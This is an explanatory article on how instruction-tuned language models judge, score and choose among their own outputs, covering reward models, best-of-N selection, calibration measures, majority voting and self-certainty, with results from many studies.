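# How instruction-tuned language models judge and choose among their own outputs

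## Generating, scoring, choosing and revising outputs

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An instruction-tuned language model has also learned, through further training, to carry out requests stated in words. Some of those requests can involve judging its own work, such as scoring an answer, picking the best of five, or checking whether a revision followed an editor's comments. Self-evaluation is a model's judgment of its own output, and self-selection is its choice of one output from several of its own. Developers use these judgments and choices to decide which answer a user sees and which texts go into the model's next round of training.

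Having models judge their own outputs is appealing largely because it saves human labour. Training needs some signal of which outputs are good, and people cannot read everything a model writes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for a label from a model. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, that once a model nears its supervisors' level in some field, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. If a model could judge its own work reliably, people could write a modest number of careful judgments and leave the model to apply them to outputs that nobody has time to read. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) divides the work this way,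 with people writing comments and a model checking which revisions followed them. Whether models can judge themselves that well is disputed, and a bad judge damages training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels are consistent and biased, so collecting more labels averages out the noise but leaves the bias in the training data.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

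Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far, and a sampling procedure draws one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains. An unusual token drawn early changes the context for every later token, so the same prompt submitted five times can produce five different programs. Outputs sampled from a model for the same input are called candidates.

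A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draws vary. The model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each token, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If three possible tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 87%, 12% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 51%, 31% and 19%. Candidates sampled at low temperatures are therefore nearly identical. Raising the temperature makes them more varied but also produces more unlikely tokens, a tradeoff that *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also describes.

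How much variety is useful depends on how the candidates will be used. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. For one small version, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one try at each problem, and 0.8 when it had a hundred tries and needed only one success.

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to answer a request instead of just continuing the text. Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had only learned to predict text. It named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with instruction tuning and further training on human preferences, answered in two sentences and stopped.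 Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but the data are example requests with good responses. Developers count the model's errors only on the responses, so that it learns to answer requests and not to write them. There is little point in asking a model without this training whether a summary is accurate, because it may just continue the text.

### Rewards and reward models

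A reward is a number that represents how good an output is. It can come from a person's rating, the share of tests that a program passes, or a reward model, a model that assigns rewards to outputs.

The standard reward model learns from comparison feedback, labels that mark which of two outputs is better. As Lambert describes the construction, developers usually start from the instruction-tuned model and add a small layer that produces a single number in place of next-token probabilities. They then fit the rewards r to this formula, the Bradley-Terry model of preference:

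P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predictions, and a reward of 3.2 alone is no evidence that an answer is correct.

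Comparison feedback is quick to give but carries little detail. Someone who prefers the second of two summaries may have disliked the first for a wrong date or for its length, and the label is the same either way. Language feedback, which is free text on what is wrong with an output or how to improve it, records the reason but is harder to convert into a numerical score.

### Four operations

Discussions of "self-improvement" often conflate four processes. A system can score one output, choose among several, or revise one, with or without feedback. Developers can also finetune the model on the selected or revised outputs, which changes the model itself.

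Best-of-N combines generating and scoring by sampling N candidates, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. A judge can also choose without scores, by comparing candidates in pairs or by looking at the whole set and naming one.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, distinguishes selectors, which can only return an answer already in the candidate pool, from revisers, which can write a new one. A reviser can produce a correct answer when every candidate was wrong, but it can also make a correct answer wrong. Improvement after revision reflects both the ability to find errors and the ability to fix them, and the final score alone does not separate the two.

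Finetuning on chosen outputs, often called rejection sampling, begins with the same generate-and-score procedure as best-of-N. Best-of-N doesn't change the model and requires N samples for every new request. Finetuning moves this sampling into training, so the model also trains on any mistakes in the selection. The selection rule affects what the model learns too. In an example from Lambert, five prompts have four scored candidates each. Keeping the best candidate for each prompt gives every prompt one training example. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives one prompt two examples and another none, because none of that prompt's candidates scored above 0.6. The second rule therefore favours prompts the model already handles well.

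### The best that choosing can do

Oracle selection picks a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. Researchers use the answer key to compute its accuracy, which is the upper limit for any selector working on the same candidates.

Suppose each of five independent samples has a 40% chance of being right. A random pick is right 40% of the time. All five are wrong with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so oracle selection scores about 92%. Now suppose a real selector reaches 55%. That is 15 points above the random pick, out of a possible 52, and the selector has recovered about 29% of the possible gain:

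share recovered = (selector − single sample) / (oracle − single sample)

The share of the possible gain that a selector recovers separates the quality of the judge from the quality of the pool, which a raw score does not. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A single attempt by the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%, and a selector built from model judgments reached 76.4%, recovering 78% of the possible gain. On 89% of the tasks that the selector missed, none of the eight attempts was correct, so no judge could have picked a correct one.

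In work on code, oracle selection usually appears as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing k programs and checking whether any passes gives a very noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c that pass, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of k would contain a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

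Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass. Pass@1 is therefore 0.25, and the formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.95. The simpler calculation, 1 − 0.75¹⁰, gives 0.94. The difference is small here, but Chen and colleagues show that the simpler calculation is biased. A high pass@k is evidence that a model can produce a correct program within k tries, but a user who needs one program and has no tests may never see it.

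### Why the real ceiling is lower

The 92% in the example depends on assuming that samples are independent and have the same chance of success on every problem. Real problems differ in difficulty, so a failed first sample is a sign that the problem is hard and the next sample will probably fail too. Three problems that Chen and colleagues print as illustrations had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average 36%. Applying that average to every problem gives oracle selection over five samples an 89% chance of success. Calculating each problem separately gives chances of nearly 100%, 61% and 2%, which average 54%.

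The software repair tasks show the same shortfall. Eight independent attempts with a 67% success rate each would put the ceiling above 99.9%, but the measured ceiling was 79.0%, and doubling the attempts to sixteen raised it only to 79.2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that as samples increase, oracle selection approaches a limit equal to the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving. The remaining tasks are blind spots, which the model cannot solve however many times it is sampled. A plateau at sixteen attempts does not prove that the limit has been reached, since a task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would usually fail all sixteen, just as an impossible one would.

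Sometimes a model's sampled answers are so similar that choosing among them can barely improve accuracy. Hu sampled five answers per question from Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with lettered options. All five answers were the same letter in 87.5% of the pools. The first sample was right 47.6% of the time, and an oracle that picked a correct answer whenever the pool contained one was right 50.7% of the time.

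### A model's own judgment and outside evidence

A selector can draw on the model's own judgment and on outside evidence. The model's judgment may be its verdict on a text, its preference between two texts, or the probability it gave to the words as it wrote them. Outside evidence does not depend on the model's opinion. It includes human labels, matches with a reference answer, and the results of unit tests (short programs that check whether code returns what it should). Outside evidence can also be wrong. If there are too few tests to catch a bug, the false-positive rate rises, which is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right.

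Tests that a model writes for itself are only partly an independent check. The computer runs them, but the expected results are the model's guesses, and Hu notes that the tests can share the model's blind spots.

The same work compares these signals on one fixed set of candidates. Qwen3.6-35B generated five per problem on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model that reads the candidates and picks one is from the same family, so the setup is close to self-selection.

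| Selector | Correct | Share of possible gain recovered | Wrong first samples replaced by right ones | Right first samples lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 72.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Model-written tests | 75.0% | 23% | 80 | 2 |
| Same-family model reads and picks | 75.8% | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.5% | 69% | 235 | 0 |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 100% | 339 | 0 |

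The public tests recovered more than twice as much as the model's reading. This comparison may favor the public tests, because they may overlap with the official tests that decide correctness, and Hu checked for overlap on only 50 of the 1,055 problems. The two middle selectors, the model's reading and the model-written tests, are statistically tied but behave differently. Selection by reading corrected many answers but lost about half as many good ones. The model-written tests seldom did harm, partly because on nearly two thirds of the problems no candidate passed them or there were no tests to run, so the system fell back on the first sample. Their verdicts on individual programs matched the official result 53% of the time, compared with 93% for the public tests.

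Giving a judge more information can also improve its choices. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a judging model access to the surrounding code repository while keeping the pool of candidate software repairs fixed. The share of the possible gain that the model recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

GPQA-Diamond answers can't be checked by running tests, so the same-family selector had to judge them by reading alone. Compared with always taking the first sample, it replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 5 of 594 pools and a right answer with a wrong one in 15, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

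## Asking a model how good its own answer is

Software needs the model's judgment as a number to rank the model's answers or discard the bad ones. Developers can get this number in several ways, which differ in how much computation they need and in what the number means.

### Scoring a yes or a no

A developer can show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and look at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The score compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

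score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.42 to "Yes" and 0.18 to "No", the score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 0.70. The remaining 0.40 belongs to tokens that would start some other reply, such as "The" or "It", and the score ignores it, however large it is. Probabilities of 0.007 and 0.003 also give 0.70, even though the model would then almost never answer yes or no. Asking for a one-word answer or a lettered option should keep most of the probability on the two answer tokens.

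The probability the model assigns to "Yes" gives more detail than the reply itself. Two answers that would both get a "Yes" might score 0.70 and 0.95, so a developer can still rank them. InstructRM, a method for rating summaries, uses this kind of score as its reward.

This method works only if the developer can see token probabilities. The procedure in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the log probabilities of the twenty most likely tokens, finds the one for "True", and converts it back to a probability. Many commercial services don't release these figures. Without them, a developer can ask the same question ten times and count the yeses, but that takes ten calls instead of one, and the score can only move in steps of 0.1.

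### Stated confidence, grades, checklists and agreement

A model can also state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. One prompt in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) offers a ten-point scale of phrases, starting with "Almost no chance" for a probability below 0.1. This method works on any model because the confidence is ordinary text. For the same reason, the stated confidence may have little to do with the information inside the model about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, but their stated confidence followed a different and almost unrelated pattern.

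For an essay or a product description, "correct" may not mean much, so developers ask the model for a grade instead, often from 1 to 10. Whole-number grades produce many ties. If token probabilities are available, averaging the grades weighted by their probabilities breaks the ties. For example, a model that assigns probability 0.5 to a grade of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9 gives an average grade of 7.7. A grade of 7 does not mean a 70% chance that the answer is good, unless someone has checked that about 70% of answers with that grade are good.

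A rubric splits the grade into a list of yes-or-no criteria. For a news summary, these might include giving the right date, naming both companies, and staying under 100 words. A summary that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8 if the criteria have equal weight. Checking each criterion separately shows where an answer went wrong, but a rubric misses any fault not on the list, and a judge can still favour its own text when using a rubric.

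A developer can score an answer by how often the model repeats it. The developer asks the original question several more times and counts how many of the new answers match the first, so the model never has to judge its own answer. Matches are easy to count when answers are letters or numbers and much harder when they are paragraphs. Majority voting uses the same count to choose an answer instead of scoring one.

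| Method | Needs token probabilities? | Model calls beyond the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no score | Yes | One |
| Yes-or-no question, counting replies | No | One per reply, often ten |
| Stated confidence | No | None if it comes with the answer, otherwise one |
| Numerical grade | Only for averaging | One |
| Rubric | No | One for the whole list, or one per criterion |
| Agreement | No | One per extra sample |

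### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. It discriminates if it tends to score right answers above wrong ones. A judge can have either property without the other.

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If five of ten answers are right, a judge that gives every answer a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. A judge that gives the right answers 99% and the wrong ones 90% separates them perfectly, but its average confidence is 94.5% when only half the answers are right.

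Three common measures assess these judges very differently. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

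| Measure | Always says 50% | Says 99% if right, 90% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.445 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.25 | 0.405 |

The second judge is ideal for best-of-N, because only the order of the scores matters. Its scores would mislead a user who wanted to know whether to trust an answer, but a developer can fix this fairly easily by using some labelled examples to learn that "90%" from this judge means wrong, and then converting the scores. The first judge gives every answer the same score, so converting its scores can't help.

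A high AUROC can overstate how useful a judge is for choosing among candidate answers. Researchers usually compute AUROC across different questions, so a judge can do well just by scoring answers to hard questions lower. If it gives every candidate for a hard question the same low score, its scores don't help pick one.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the yes-or-no method on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had been trained only to predict text. They had a model answer a question, then gave it that answer in a second prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability the model assigned to option A P(True). On trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more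 often than its answers overall.

The method depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed close to 50%. Adding examples from the same task improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as programs. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may be close to the limit of what it can tell apart, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

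In a brief test, models with further training on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. Such training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a 99% probability on one of two options falls to 86%.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models of the time that had been through this kind of training, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Many of them did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated these from ten samples. On trivia, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.068 when it stated its confidence as a percentage, compared with 0.140 for agreement among samples and 0.164 for the yes-or-no question. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often reduced the error of stated confidence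 further, from 0.234 to 0.065 on science questions. Phrases such as "Likely", converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people, worked about as well as percentages.

Stating confidence improved ChatGPT's calibration more than its discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured accuracy when the system answers its most confident questions first, on a scale where 1 is best. On trivia, stated confidence scored 0.879 and agreement scored 0.869. On science, the scores were 0.744 and 0.752. The gain was clear only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where stated confidence scored 0.545 and agreement scored 0.418. The benefit also varied by model. Claude 1's stated percentages were worse calibrated than its agreement scores on two of the three question sets.

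In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) trained judges on models' ratings of their own answers. An instruction-tuned model answered thousands of requests and graded its answers from 1 to 10, comparing each with a reference answer. The researchers adjusted each grade for how close the answer was in meaning to the reference. They then trained a judge to predict these grades without seeing the reference, so that it could grade answers to new requests. A system could withhold any answer that the judge graded below a chosen threshold.

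Using the judge to pick the best of 32 answers from WizardLM-13B, an open-weight model, raised that model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 89.17 to 92.48, and from 12.03 to 15.90 on the test's second version. But the reference answers had given the judge outside evidence during training, so these gains do not show how well a model can judge answers unaided. Ye and Ng also validated the grades mainly by their correlation with GPT-4's, which would not reveal errors the judge shared with GPT-4.

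### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This skill transferred only partly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Including that task in the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853.

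In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) trained ten open-weight models to estimate the probability they gave to the correct option on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence was essentially unrelated to this probability, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. Some of that gain may come from a change in method, because a small added component read the trained models' confidence from their activations instead of having them write it as text.

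The researchers then compared the trained confidence with the models' consistency, meaning how concentrated their probabilities were on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all four options are equally probable and 1 when the model is certain of one option. Suppose a model puts 97% on option B and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not B is correct, but its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if B is correct and 0.01 if B is wrong.

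On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence tracked accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test covered new topics, the model's confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, confidence also tracked consistency instead. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

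Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy for a capable model, whose consistent answers are usually right. It fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it often chose the same wrong option so reliably that its real accuracy on that question was close to zero. Yax and colleagues argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so such errors "may not be detectable from the inside".

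The arithmetic results suggest that a model can learn which kinds of questions it consistently gets wrong, if it is given labelled questions similar to those it will face. The experiment also covered only small models that recalled facts without reasoning and gave their confidence before answering. A model that reads a finished solution has more evidence to judge by, and may find an algebra error even if it had reported high confidence in the answer.

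### Errors that a model repeats

Drawing more samples can't expose an error that every sample contains. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, then sampled three more answers to each. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three new answers repeated the error. Sonnet got eight wrong, and the same happened on two. In separating right answers from wrong ones, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, while the confidence that the models stated with their answers reached 0.956 and 0.937. With so few errors the exact figures are uncertain, but stated confidence did better on both models and required no extra samples.

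The problem can be much worse on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the runs on GPQA-Diamond, the science questions that Hu also used. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often and were about as accurate.

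Agreement between samples can still improve on stated confidence alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models that reason at length before answering. On mathematics, stated confidence from one sample had an AUROC of 0.713, and agreement between two samples had 0.706. Averaging the two signals over two samples gave 0.842, higher than the 0.814 for stated confidence from eight samples. The gains were smaller in other sciences and the humanities, and Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar average on trivia. One plausible reason is that a model is unlikely to repeat a slip in a long calculation in its next sample, but will probably repeat a false belief about a historical fact.

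### How well current models judge themselves

Developers publish little about how well their models judge their own answers. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 report was the last for a major model release to include calibration curves. None of the later reports it surveyed, up to those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave any calibration measure. The evidence on recent models therefore comes mostly from outside researchers, and the results vary widely by task.

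GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence closely matched its accuracy on two tasks. When it had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, its confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On the chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it averaged 97.9% confidence and got 97.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as confident on the quiz but got 84.3% right, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy.

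OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its ability to solve problems in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model choose open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). The design probably widens this gap, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to select overestimates. The estimates still helped predict which problems the model would settle, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

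Newer models can still be overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained fabricated claims, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 18 and 16 percentage points. Among the specialised judging models in the same test, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. Claude models were better calibrated when labelling text for social science research. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median calibration errors of 0.066 for Opus 5 and 0.073 for Fable 5.1. Developers who need calibrated confidence therefore have to measure calibration on their own task.

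The wording of the request also matters. Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent ways, for instance requesting the chance that an answer was wrong instead of right. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, rewording moved the confidence across an 80% threshold, which would change whether a system using that threshold showed them.

Judging long pieces of work seems harder than judging short answers. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored its own 32 attempts at a computer task. Only one attempt had worked, but the model scored 31 as successes. This is an extreme case from a small model, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in the leading models of early 2026. Each model wrote software patches for 100 difficult tasks, and another copy of it then estimated the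 chance that each patch worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC figures are more worrying than the overconfidence. A developer could correct the overconfidence by rescaling the estimates, but the rescaled estimates would still barely separate working patches from broken ones.

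Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT model's estimates dropped by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. Claude's estimates dropped more on the bad patches, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

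One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer with instructions to find bugs traced the data further, to a later function that would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

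## Choosing one answer from several samples

A system that has sampled several candidates usually has to return one. It can choose the most common final answer, prompt a model to compare the candidates, or rank them by a score. These methods differ in which outputs they can handle, how much compute they need and how they fail.

| Method | Outputs it can handle | Cost beyond sampling N candidates | Typical failure |
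|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Short answers, and programs if the system can run them | Almost none | The most common answer is wrong |
| Universal Self-Consistency | Any text | One call, with every candidate in the prompt | The model loses track of many candidates, or most of them share an error |
| Self-certainty | Any text | Almost none, but it needs full token probabilities | A wrong candidate has a very high score |
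| Separate grading | Any text | At least N calls | Several candidates tie for the top grade |
| Generative selection | Any text that fits in the prompt | One long call, or several in a tournament | A weak judge does little better than chance |

### Majority voting

Majority voting returns the final answer that appears most often among the candidates. The winner needs only a plurality, so four votes out of ten are enough if no other answer has more. Researchers also call the method self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). In that paper, models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the vote counted only the final answers of 40 samples. Voting improved arithmetic for all four models tested, compared with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the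 grade-school word problems of GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

Voting can select the right answer even when a model is usually wrong, provided that its errors are spread across many different answers. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time, the right answer will almost always get the most votes in a large sample. But if the right answer still comes up 30% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, accuracy on the question falls from 30% towards zero as the number of samples grows.

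Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each GPQA-Diamond question 64 times. The vote was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were fewer but larger than the losses.

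On these questions, agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether the vote was right, so accepting the vote only when they agree strongly is not a reliable remedy. Even where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than its accuracy where the samples agreed least, and Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

Voting works better with stronger models, but a different selector can still improve on the vote only when the right answer is among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three open-weight reasoning models answered 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer only 43% of the time.

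Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses and replaced the voted answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the extra responses were more reasoning from the same model, they almost never changed the answer. Programs that the model wrote to compute the answer did better. When at least six of the eight had to agree, they corrected about 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Responses from a more accurate second model corrected up to 9 per 100, but combining the two models had no clear advantage over using the better one alone.

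### Universal Self-Consistency

Two good summaries of the same report will not match word for word, so a program cannot find the most common answer by counting exact matches. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the candidates in one prompt and asked the model that wrote them to pick the most consistent one. In one example, the question called for a list of names, and every candidate gave a different list. The model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others. The researchers expected consistency to be easier to judge than quality because all the evidence for consistency is in the prompt.

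They tested the method with eight candidates from two models of the time, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column of the table gives the result of an exact vote on the same candidates, where one was possible. For the two programming tasks, this vote was done by running the programs and grouping those with the same output.

| Task and measure | Model | Random candidate | Greedy decoding | Universal Self-Consistency | Exact vote |
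|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | PaLM 2-L | 82.9 | 85.7 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, % correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.5 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH (competition problems), % correct | PaLM 2-L | 28.0 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| MATH, % correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3 | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries), % correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| ARCADE (Python notebooks), % correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.8 | 26.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
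| GovReport (summaries), ROUGE-1 | PaLM 2-L | 38.5 | 38.8 | 40.2 | – |
| SummScreen (summaries), ROUGE-1 | PaLM 2-L | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.7 | – |
| TruthfulQA, % truthful | PaLM 2-L | 62.9 | 62.1 | 67.7 | – |
| TruthfulQA, % truthful | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.6 | 79.8 | 82.5 | – |

On mathematics and code, the model chose about as well as an exact vote did, without using a rule to extract answers or running the programs.

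The summarisation results are weaker evidence. In GovReport, the model writes summaries of about 500 words for government documents that average 7,900 words. In SummScreen, it writes a 100-word recap of a television episode from its transcript. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Selection raised it by a little over one point on each task compared with greedy decoding. BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, rose only from 62.7 to 62.8 on GovReport and fell from 58.7 to 58.3 on SummScreen. Asking the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised ROUGE-1 further, to 42.4 on GovReport and 33.0 on SummScreen, but neither score measures whether the added details are true.

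Shuffling the candidates made little difference, but adding more of them did not always help. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when the prompt held 16 candidates instead of eight, and on SummScreen the gains stopped after five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble with long prompts and with counting. Small models may gain nothing. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) later found, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, that Llama-3.1-8B did worse when choosing among its own programs than with greedy decoding. Even a model that compares candidates perfectly will pick a wrong answer if most of them share the error.

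### Self-certainty

Kang and colleagues proposed scoring each candidate from the probabilities that the model computed while writing it. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities at each step are from uniform, meaning equal for every token, and averages the result over the text:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the candidate, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities would score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.08.

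The model has already computed these numbers, so the score takes almost no extra computation and works on essays and programs as well as short answers. But developers need the whole set of probabilities, and the hosted service Bahuguna used returned only five per token.

A simpler score averages the log probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Kang and colleagues found that this average tended to be higher for responses that never reached an answer, including ones that got stuck repeating text. Self-certainty was low for those responses, and it was little higher for long responses than for short ones.

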